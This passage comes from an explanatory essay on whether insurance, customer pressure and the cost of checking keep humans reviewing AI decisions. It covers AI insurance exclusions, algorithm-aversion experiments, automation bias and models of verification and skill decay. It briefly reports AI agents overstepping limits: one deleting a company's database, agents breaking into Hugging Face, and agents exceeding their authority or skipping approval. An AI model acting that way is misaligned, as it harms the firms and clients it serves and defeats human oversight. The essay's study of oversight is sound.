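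Cyber policies have a similar gap. They are normally written for intrusions, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid access token, so Infosecurity Magazine doubts that they would cover such a loss. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review mentioned by CSIS advised security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. One commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

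In these cases, a firm that removes the person does risk losing its cover, but this is because the policy wording is old, not because an insurer has judged that the person made the work safer. The firm can avoid this risk by buying a policy that names AI agents.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurers have trouble pricing AI risks because they have little experience of the losses. False statements by AI cost Air Canada less than C$1,000, while a solar company is demanding more than $110 million from Google over a false AI summary. Insurers worry more about many simultaneous claims than about a single huge one. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. But he thinks they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000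 losses" at once.

The earlier example of 1,000 bookkeeping services shows why. Each has a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer receives about ten claims a year on average, and more than twenty less than once every 500 years. It collects $1 million to cover the average year's claims and needs perhaps another $1 million in reserve. If the errors all come from one flaw in a shared model, it needs $99 million in reserve, because all the claims arrive together. Investors expect a return on the reserve. At 5% a year, this adds $50 to each service's premium in the first case and $4,950 in the second. The premium rises from $1,050 to $5,950, before the insurer's other costs, although the average loss is the same.

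Human reviewers could be worth a great deal to this insurer. Suppose each service has a reviewer with an independent 70% chance of catching the shared error. About 300 services would then suffer a loss instead of 1,000. The average loss per service would fall by only $700 a year, but the premium would fall by nearly $4,200 because the insurer would also need a much smaller reserve. The insurer would then have a stronger reason to want reviewers than the services do, and could offer a discount to encourage services to use them.

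This works only if the reviewers don't all miss the same thing, and if the insurer can tell that they really check. CSIS writes that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of a shared fault. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers avoid this risk by refusing to pay when one AI failure affects many customers at once. Each service then bears its own loss in an event that could ruin many of them.

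### Policies that do cover AI

While general liability insurers add AI exclusions, other insurers sell *affirmative AI cover*, which is insurance that states explicitly which AI losses it pays for. Leading cyber insurers have started to confirm that their policies still cover a security failure if AI caused it. In April, the American cyber insurer Cowbell (2026) launched a policy that expressly covers AI incidents at companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. The policy has limits of up to $10 million.

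These promises can cover less than they seem to. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a set of cyber policies worth $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The insurer AXA XL covers some generative AI risks for companies that develop or run their own models but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so its policy would not help the bookkeeping service. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could rule out most large language models, whether or not a person reviews their output.

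Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. If the agreed rate for the bookkeeping service were 2%, the service would bear the cost of the 200 errors it expects in 10,000 payments. If the AI made 300 errors, the policy would pay. This protects the service against a bad estimate of p. The risk of a bad estimate is one of the better reasons for a cautious firm to keep people while it learns how often a new system fails.

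In January 2027, Cowbell will start offering small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an "AI Incident", including when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without required approval or produces inaccurate output. The policy may cover money that the firm can't recover, the cost of correcting the output, and claims by other people.

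*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's examples, which could have happened at the bookkeeping service. An AI agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates and without human review, and the clients demand compensation for their penalties. The phrase "without required approval" suggests that the firm had an approval step and the AI skipped it. But the tax example mentions no such step, and inaccurate output is enough to trigger the cover, so a firm that never had a reviewer could apparently claim too. Cowbell advertises the policy for losses "when AI agents act without human approval", and how far that cover extends will depend on the final wording.

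Medicine is harder to insure. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, avoids anything related to medical diagnostics and any application focused on mental health, Newsmax reports. It seems to reject the whole field, including systems that work with a doctor. Corgi (2026), an insurer for start-ups, sells an add-on that covers "autonomous system failures", but its announcement doesn't mention medicine. Cover for an AI that treats patients alone may still be obtainable, since an insurer could write a policy for a single project without offering it to everyone.

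### Controls on paper, or a person

If insurers were going to keep people in AI decisions, the clearest sign would be a policy that pays only when a person approved the decision. The specialist insurers have published other conditions:

| Insurer | What it examines or requires |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An agreed accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Tests of the model, and risk management that meets international standards |
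| AIUC | Certification against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Beazley | Answers to set questions about how the firm governs its AI |
| Cowbell | How the firm monitors its AI, how much authority the AI has, and what controls exist |

Cowbell's question about authority comes closest to a requirement for human approval. Presumably a firm that lets its agent pay any invoice will pay a higher premium than one that limits it to $500, but Cowbell hasn't announced that either must have a human in the loop. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices depend on how safe an agent proves when auditors try to make it fail. A firm could lower its price by using a better agent, or by adding a human reviewer if the audit includes the reviewer. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax that the purpose of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions. If so,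 an insurer that required human oversight would remove much of the benefit its customers had bought.

Still, a firm can create such a condition for itself. Suppose the service writes on its application that a bookkeeper approves every payment above $500, but dismisses her before signing the policy. After a large claim, the insurer may argue that the application was false and try to cancel the cover. The National Law Review warns of this risk for any firm that misdescribes its use of AI. The risk gives the service a reason to keep its promise, though it could instead promise less on the application and perhaps pay a higher premium.

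Insurers would also struggle to enforce a stricter rule. They can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully its staff check the output. An employee who approves payments without reading the invoices would produce the same paperwork as one who reads them. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, which CSIS cites, insurers said they collected little data on AI use when deciding whom to cover.

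In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the American scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. AI insurance shows signs of the same competition, since Testudo promises customers that its policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Other branches of insurance did better. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the body behind the country's fire codes, and car insurers later paid for crash tests that changed how makers design cars. CSIS hopes that independent inspectors can do something similar for AI. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of such inspectors, sponsored CSIS's research.

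Successful inspections may well make AI both safer and easier to run without people. In the first table, the owner with $200,000 kept her bookkeeper because she feared bankruptcy. Once an insurer offers to cover the AI for $7,500 a year, with or without a reviewer, she no longer has that reason to keep the bookkeeper. Klaimee, a start-up that insures AI agents, markets its policies by promising customers that they can use agents widely with peace of mind.

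Future exclusions could still depend on whether a person approves what the AI does. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that ISO was working on new exclusions for agentic AI, according to CSIS. If these apply only to actions that nobody approved, a clerk who clicks "approve" would keep a shop covered, and firms would have a direct reason to employ one. If they apply to any use of an agent, the clerk's approval would make no difference. Insuraviews analysts cited by Big “I” expect some future exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that a firm has disclosed and can audit. A fully automated shop with good records could qualify for such an exception.

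## Whether customers punish the absence of people

Customers do not need to go to court to punish a firm that removes its people. A client who learns that nobody reads her invoices may move to another bookkeeping service, demand a lower price or insist that a person approve her payments. If enough clients do this, the service has a reason to keep its bookkeeper even where no law would make it pay for an error.

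### Two ways to lose business

In the earlier example, lost custom (R) was $250 per error, because one error in ten drove away a client worth $2,500. That rate could arise if 40% of clients notice an error in their payments, half of those can tell that no human was involved and hold this against the service, and half of that group have another service to go to (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%). If any of the three shares falls to zero, R does too.

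The third share depends on what other firms do. When the first bookkeeping service dismisses its staff, unhappy clients can go to any rival. Once every service has done so, a client who leaves only swaps one AI for another. The first firm to defect, which is the one the worry is about, therefore loses the most customers, and each firm that follows loses fewer. A service that later rehired people might still win over the clients who wanted them.

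Some clients also dislike full automation when nothing has gone wrong. That loss arises on every payment, so it doesn't belong in R. If clients will pay m more per payment when a person checks it, the bookkeeper is worth keeping when:

**d × p × (λL + R) + m > c**

At a 1% error rate and full liability, her check costs $5 but saves only $3.50, so the service would let her go. If clients pay $2 more for checked payments, it keeps her. A better AI reduces the first term but not m, so a lasting preference for human service could keep people employed after errors have become rare. Psychologists have tested, with money at stake, whether people have such a preference and how they react to a machine's mistakes.

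### Betting on a person or a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read the applications of real past students and forecast each student's rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned participants to first see 15 of the model's forecasts, make 15 of their own, do both, or do neither. After each forecast, participants learned the student's true rank. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

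The model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But those who had seen the model's results chose it significantly less often than those who hadn't. They were also less confident in it, averaging 2.49 on a five-point scale compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

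The same drop in bets on the model appeared in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of them, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even this group bet on it less often than people who hadn't seen it work, though in one of the four studies the difference could have been due to chance.

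The effect is real but limited. In the largest study, among people who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Part of the drop may be people correcting expectations that were too high, since those with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it did so for six.

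This result is mixed for the reply to the worry. Customers who react like these participants would punish a firm more for its AI's errors than for a clerk's, which raises R for full automation. But they would do so even where the AI is more accurate, so pressure from customers could preserve worse decisions.

### The opposite preference

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer the machine. They asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise it. The measure was the weight that a participant gave to the advice:

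**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. (Both were true, since the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.) On average, participants moved 30% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to people, and 45% when it was attributed to the algorithm. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the rank of pop songs (37% versus 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% versus 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

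The two teams' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but showed participants no past results. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their pay, 88% preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. People who haven't seen the model fail tend to trust it, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people respond after seeing it fail.

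A customer chooses between a machine and someone else's clerk, rather than between a machine and her own judgment, so her position is closer to the 88% case than to the 66% one. But the "other participant" in the 88% case was an amateur, and she might trust a trained bookkeeper more.

A customer also seldom learns the right answer. In the 2015 studies, participants who saw forecasts also saw the true result after each one, but a client of the bookkeeping service may never find out that it paid the wrong amount. The traveller misled by Air Canada's chatbot discovered the mistake only when the airline refused to pay. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms more readily when they see neither the algorithm nor its errors, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office.

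A firm can also soften customers' reaction without employing someone to check the AI's decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three psychologists found that people in paid forecasting tasks will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An online shop might get a similar effect by letting a customer correct the AI's description of her broken kettle before the AI decides whether to refund her.

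Each of these algorithms produced a single number, and only a few dollars were at stake. Nobody had to close an account or find a new supplier. An AI agent that talks to customers and fails unpredictably could provoke more distrust than a formula does, or less if it apologises well. The later decisions of firms that automated their customer service are therefore useful evidence, although they are harder to interpret.

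### Klarna restores an option

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024. It claimed the chatbot could do the work of more than 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna had already frozen most hiring outside engineering in 2023.

In May 2025, Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, as IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports. The chatbot handled routine questions but did poorly with cases that needed judgment or empathy. PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* quotes a second reason, that it was important for the brand that customers know "there will always be a human if you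 want".

Klarna did not return to its old way of working. Siemiatkowski said in June 2025 that the workforce had shrunk from 5,500 to 3,000 in two years and that AI had lowered the cost of customer support. The "always human" initiative gave staff more time for difficult cases and complaints. PYMNTS reports that it also let Klarna rely less on outsourcing, so some of the human work may have moved from contractors to employees. In 2026, Klarna had about 3,000 staff, and Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company won't replace people who leave.

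Klarna's reversal is evidence that poor automated service can hurt a firm enough for it to spend money on people. It's weaker evidence that customers left, since Siemiatkowski spoke of quality and reputation, not lost accounts. Klarna was also a few months from going public, when any company wants to look good to its customers.

### Commonwealth Bank reverses a small cut, then makes a larger one

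In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI system. It then withdrew the plan and said it had made the announcement in "error", according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* attributes the reversal to pressure from the Finance Sector Union. IBTimes Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026) also mentions pushback, and evidence that call volumes hadn't fallen as the bank expected after it introduced a voice bot.

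The calls are the closest thing in this case to a customer reaction. People kept phoning, so the bank still needed staff to answer, and automation saved less than planned. That penalty is different from losing customers, and it disappears when the bot gets better at resolving calls.

The bank's system seems to have got better at resolving messages. Rachel Round, a manager at the bank, said about 84.6% of "self-service messaging interactions" were resolved within the messaging channel in May 2026, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age describes this as almost nine in ten customer conversations needing no employee, which is probably an overstatement because Round's figure covers only self-service messages. The system can still pass a sensitive conversation to a person, with the AI suggesting replies in the background.

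Around July 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of workers at Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs answering the bank's online chats as AI took over more of the work. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but if its report is right, the bank removed several times as many jobs abroad as the 45 it had restored in Australia. The Finance Sector Union had fought publicly for the Australian workers, which may explain the different outcomes better than anything customers did.

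### What people say and what they use

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) collected earlier findings on where consumers accept algorithms. People resist them in medicine and for tasks that seem subjective, and they feel less comfortable with service robots than with human staff. Yet more than a billion people use Google Maps for directions, and millions of Americans let dating sites suggest partners, even though that task is highly subjective.

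People can say they distrust AI and still use it heavily, partly because many of the studies ask them to imagine a choice. In one study that Logg and colleagues cite, participants who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. An actual patient might also have to consider a six-week wait for the doctor. Convenience and price affect real choices, and someone may dislike a chatbot but use it at midnight because it answers at once.

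Use of digital services can also grow because the alternative has gone. At Bankwest, a subsidiary of Commonwealth Bank, the share of customers served by digital chat rose from 27.3% in March 2024 to around 60% in April 2026. But Bankwest was changing from a branch-based bank to a digital one (Bankwest, 2026), so many of those customers had little choice. The increase also doesn't show that customers accept full automation, because the AI suggests answers to staff, who reply to the customers. On the day Bankwest published these figures, its parent confirmed 119 job cuts, about 43 of them at Bankwest, but denied that AI was the main cause.

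Neither surveys nor usage figures measure m or R. Surveys overstate what people will pay to avoid a machine, and usage figures can include customers who would leave if they could. A more direct test would offer customers the same service with and without human review, at different prices, and record what they buy.

### Why distrust may fade

In the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model's results expected far more of it than it could deliver. This may partly explain why those who had seen the results were less confident in it. People who have used AI for years probably have more realistic expectations, so its next mistake should disappoint them less. Logg and colleagues make a similar point about weather forecasts, which most people now accept from computer models because those models have been widely used for decades. Passengers in driverless taxis can likewise judge each ride for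 themselves.

The reasons people give for preferring humans may weaken too. Participants in the 2015 studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That was true when the model was a fixed formula, but it would be less true of an AI whose supplier releases a better version every few months.

Experience can also make customers trust an AI less. The participants learned the true results of at most 15 forecasts, too few to show how trust develops over years, and none of the model's errors was catastrophic. A client who has used an AI for two years without trouble might leave for good after it empties her account. If errors become rarer and larger, distrust may surge after well-publicised failures instead of fading steadily.

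### Buyers who can ask to see the reviewer

A business that buys a service can require human review in the contract. When the bookkeeping service refunded only half of each loss, it dropped a $5 human review that would have saved it and its client $3.50 each. If the client offers $2 more per payment for the review, the service gains 50 cents and the client gains $1.50.

This agreement works only if the client can tell whether the bookkeeper checks. A large company can reserve the right to inspect the service's records, set a minimum time per invoice, or send a few false invoices to see whether anyone stops them. It can also compare the payments with its own accounts and end the contract. A shopper with a £40 refund at stake can do almost none of this, and because a check on her refund prevents only 56p of harm on average, making sure it happens wouldn't be worth her trouble. Small firms may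 be no better off than shoppers when they rent AI on a large supplier's standard terms.

Klarna treats its business customers differently from its shoppers. Siemiatkowski expects AI to take over much office work, but he told a podcast in 2026 that the people who deal with companies such as Nike and Shein will stay because human connection is vital there. This is only a prediction, and those staff manage relationships rather than check an AI's decisions. Still, Nike can take its business elsewhere, and Klarna would notice the loss.

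The break-even rule still applies under a contract. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the $5 check prevents only $3.50 of harm, and no price for it would leave both sides better off. The client would do better to ask for a lower fee or a guarantee that the service pays for every error.

### Where custom protects people

The three conditions hold to very different degrees across markets. The entries below are rough judgments, and individual firms will differ:

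| Who is affected | Can they tell that nobody reviewed it? | Can they judge the result? | Can they go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large client of a bookkeeping service | Yes, by inspecting records | Yes, from its own accounts | Yes, when the contract ends |
| Bank customer asking a simple question | Often | Usually soon | Yes, with some effort |
| Shopper refused a refund | Rarely | Partly | Yes, for her next purchase |
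| Borrower refused a loan | Rarely | Hardly | Only if another lender decides differently |
| Applicant for a public benefit | Rarely | Hardly | No |

Pressure from customers protects human review most in the first row, but even there only while the review is worth its price. It protects review least in the last two rows, where a wrong decision may do the most damage to the person affected. If people are to stay involved in those decisions, law or the institution's own policy will have to require it.

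In consumer markets, customer demand mainly protects the jobs of people whom customers can see. Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries and retrained many of its call centre staff as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK. Its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Those jobs exist because customers value the advice, but helping someone choose a kitchen doesn't involve checking the chatbot's answers.

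A firm can sell human contact without human judgment. Logg and colleagues describe how the clothing company Stitch Fix, which combines algorithms with human stylists, puts a personal note from a stylist in every box to draw attention to the stylists' role. The bookkeeping service could similarly give each client a friendly account manager who never checks the invoices. If clients can't tell the difference, the service collects the premium m even though no one checks the AI's work for errors.

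## Whether human checking works and lasts

The earlier examples assumed that the bookkeeper catches 70% of the AI's errors, but real reviewers may catch far fewer. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. If 2% of payments are wrong and each error costs the service $500, the bookkeeper's $5 check pays for itself only if she catches at least half of the errors. If she caught as few as the doctors did, each check would save an average of $2.50 to $3.30, so the service would drop her even if it had to pay for every error.

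That is one study of one task, and checking an amount against an invoice is probably easier than noticing what a medical message leaves out. But the reviewers were professionals working in their own field, and they still missed most of the errors.

### Why careful people miss errors

People who watch for rare events start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement* and have studied it since the 1940s. The bookkeeper faces it on an ordinary morning, because only about six of every 300 payments she checks are wrong.

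Automation bias makes this worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it can cause: *errors of commission*, when a person follows wrong advice, such as rejecting a genuine invoice because the AI labelled it a duplicate, and *errors of omission*, when she misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained both complacency and bias by how people divide their limited attention. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that experts show the bias too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. A busy person has good reason to look elsewhere if a machine is nearly always right, so the bias is not simply laziness.

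The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the machine now does the routine work that kept the operator in practice. The more reliable the system, the less operators practise and the less reason they have to pay attention, while the few cases that reach them are the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

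In the break-even rule, the catch rate can therefore fall along with the error rate.

### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer can also overrule the AI when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while those that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more gains.

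Whether combining people with AI improved accuracy depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so a website would have made more accurate decisions about reviews by using the AI alone.

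This is probably because she has to know when to overrule the AI, and someone much less accurate than the AI usually can't tell. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who judge the output of an AI that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help. As AI improves, more tasks will probably come to resemble the hotel reviews. But a bookkeeper who slightly lowers the share of correct payments may still be worth having if she stops the one transfer that would empty a client's account.

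### Two cost curves

Even a good reviewer costs money. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that AI will take on work faster than people can afford to check it. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each task two costs:

**cost to automate = i / K**

**cost to verify = w × t / S**

K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on, and as it grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. The cost of verifying the work depends instead on an expert's wage w, her experience S, and the *feedback latency* t, which is the time until anyone can tell whether the work was right. This wait is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, and years for an investment. A long wait makes verification expensive because somebody has to answer for the result in the meantime. Experience lowers the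 cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage. It pays for a check only if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, B, which is the most it is willing to spend. Suppose AI is at first worth using for 40% of tasks, and people can affordably check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard:

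| Computing power | Tasks worth automating | Automated and checked | Automated and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubled | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Quadrupled | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The table is generous to human checking, because it lets experts check more and more tasks without running out of hours.

Catalini, Hui and Wu call it "privately rational" for a firm to deploy the unchecked work, because the firm expects to pay less for its failures than for checks. Other people bear the rest of the harm. This is the break-even rule in different notation, with liability in the same role. Such firms also check too little because their checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that competitors can use for free.

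This model adds change over time to the break-even rule, which compares costs at one moment. In the model, growing computing power keeps making more tasks worth automating, while the cost of checking them stays the same or rises.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Checking may become more expensive because automation removes the work that trains reviewers. A bookkeeper learns to spot an odd invoice by handling thousands of ordinary ones as a trainee. Once AI handles the ordinary invoices, the bookkeeping service has less reason to hire trainees, and nobody is ready to replace the experienced bookkeeper when she retires. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "missing junior loop".

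In their core model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. It therefore settles at:

**S = (routine work + practice) / fraction lost**

If people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year, their stock of experience, S, settles at 5. If AI cuts routine work to 0.1, S falls to 2, and every check costs 2.5 times as much. If feedback times are spread evenly, the share of tasks people can afford to check falls from 50% to 20%. In the case shown in the last row of the table, 80% of tasks would then run unchecked.

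Experts may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data for the next system. The economists call this the "codifier's curse". Clients may benefit, though, since the next system should make fewer of the errors that the experts corrected.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites, as evidence for the missing junior loop, a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. These figures suggest that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but it will take years to find out whether this leaves fewer good reviewers.

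Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence that doctors who are already practising can lose skill. Gan and Gan report a study of several clinics that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the drop. If lost skill explains most of it, a firm could lose its ability to check AI decisions well before its experienced staff retire.

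### AI that checks AI

A firm that can't afford human checks will be tempted to buy automated ones, which get cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn of shared blind spots. Suppose a checking AI catches 90% of errors in tests, so the bookkeeping service expects two such checkers to miss only 1%. But in real use, half of the errors come from a flaw that both checkers share with the AI that pays the invoices, and each checker catches only 10% of those. Together, the two then miss about 41% of all errors, even if they are otherwise independent.

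In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The systems evidently missed different errors, which is encouraging for firms that combine different systems. But all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He also did not count false alarms, and combining every system's results could produce a lot of them.

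*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including more votes and reworded instructions, made the models usable for detecting omissions in a single note. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed most omissions, but they caught omissions about as often as factual errors. So even a mediocre human reviewer may catch some errors that a group of AI checkers would miss. This comparison is rough because the doctors and the models worked on different material.

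AI checkers can also be too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers made 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, some after seeing an elaborate record of how another system had done the work. Some overseers confidently rejected correct work after seeing these records, though the records did not make them miss more errors. A firm that sends every rejected case to a person would then pay for many pointless reviews.

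### What the economists prove and what they assume

Catalini, Hui and Wu prove that if computing power grows without limit, AI becomes worth using for every task in their model, but the share of tasks checked can never exceed the share people can afford to check. They also prove that experience falls if routine work shrinks and nobody replaces it with practice. Both results follow from simple formulas.

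However, most of the argument is built into the formulas as assumptions. The economists assume the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget, and they assume that people do less routine work as AI spreads. They also assume that AI checking AI carries a large penalty for shared errors, without estimating its size. They only sketch their account of why markets pay too little for verification, and leave the full formal treatment for a later version.

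The paper's core model and a later extension make conflicting assumptions about wages. The core model fixes the wage, so a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. In the extension, wages rise faster than experience. For example, an expert with twice the experience might earn three times as much, so each of her checks would cost 50% more. On that assumption alone, a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper. The economists could reply that experts become more expensive when they are scarce, but the extension's formula doesn't include scarcity.

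More importantly, the core model omits the possibility that growing computing power makes unchecked work more reliable. The earlier evidence on AI agents suggests that error rates for well-defined work are falling quickly. If the bookkeeping service stops checking payments because only one in a thousand is wrong, its clients may have lost very little. The argument is therefore strongest for work where mistakes take a long time to discover, because neither the firm nor its customers can tell whether the error rate has really fallen.

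### Making better use of reviewers

Selective review is the simplest remedy for a low catch rate. If the bookkeeper catches only 30% of errors, checking every payment costs $5 and saves $3. Checking only the flagged fifth of payments, which contains 80% of the errors, costs $1 and saves $2.40. One in twelve of the payments she checks is then wrong, instead of one in fifty, which should make it easier for her to stay alert.

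But good flagging can't make up for poor reviewing, which did as much damage as poor flagging in the food assistance simulation *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. When staff corrected only 60% of the errors that the AI flagged, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. The number was the same when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. In both cases the other rate was 80%, so the state fixed 48% of the detectable errors.

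The way a tool presents its advice also matters. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. The bookkeeper could enter the amount from the invoice herself before seeing what the AI had read. This takes longer, but it also keeps her in practice. Explanations from the AI are less dependable. They can make people trust it too much, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch.

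### Keeping reviewers in practice

One drawback of selective review is that a bookkeeper who sees a fifth of the payments gets less practice. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, modelled how much skill a firm would choose to maintain. In their model, staff and an automated checker both supply evidence about whether there is an error. The checker sometimes stops working, and staff then have to manage without it.

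The model explains why a better checker makes human skill less valuable. With its figures, and a limit of 5% on false alarms, a certain amount of human skill raises detection from 13% to 50% when there is no checker. With a moderately good checker, the same skill raises detection from 82% to 91%. With an excellent checker, it raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.6%. A firm that minimises its total costs will therefore pay for less practice as its checker improves. The table shows what such a firm keeps, and what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time:

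| Quality of the checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In these simulations, the firm in the table pays for all the harm it causes and isn't careless. Over a long period in which checkers sometimes work and sometimes fail, the firm with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the firm with the worst misses 15%, so giving up practice can be the right choice on average. But it is a bad choice for anyone counting on people to take over in an emergency.

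Liability still affects how much skill a firm keeps. With the middle checker, a firm that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, while a firm that bears all of the harm catches 50%.

A firm can't solve the problem by promising to retrain its staff once the checker fails. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The firm must then start with 37% more skill than it needs (1/0.9³ = 1.37) to still have enough in the last period before the training helps.

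Requiring a minimum level of skill is more direct. In the simulation, a rule that people must always be able to catch half of the errors adds nothing to the firm's costs with the two weaker checkers, because the firms already meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15%. The firm can also accept more false alarms during a failure. Letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises the share of errors caught in the worst case from 21.5% to 50.6%. Or the firm can stop work until the checker is running again, which may be the cheapest option for invoices that aren't urgent.

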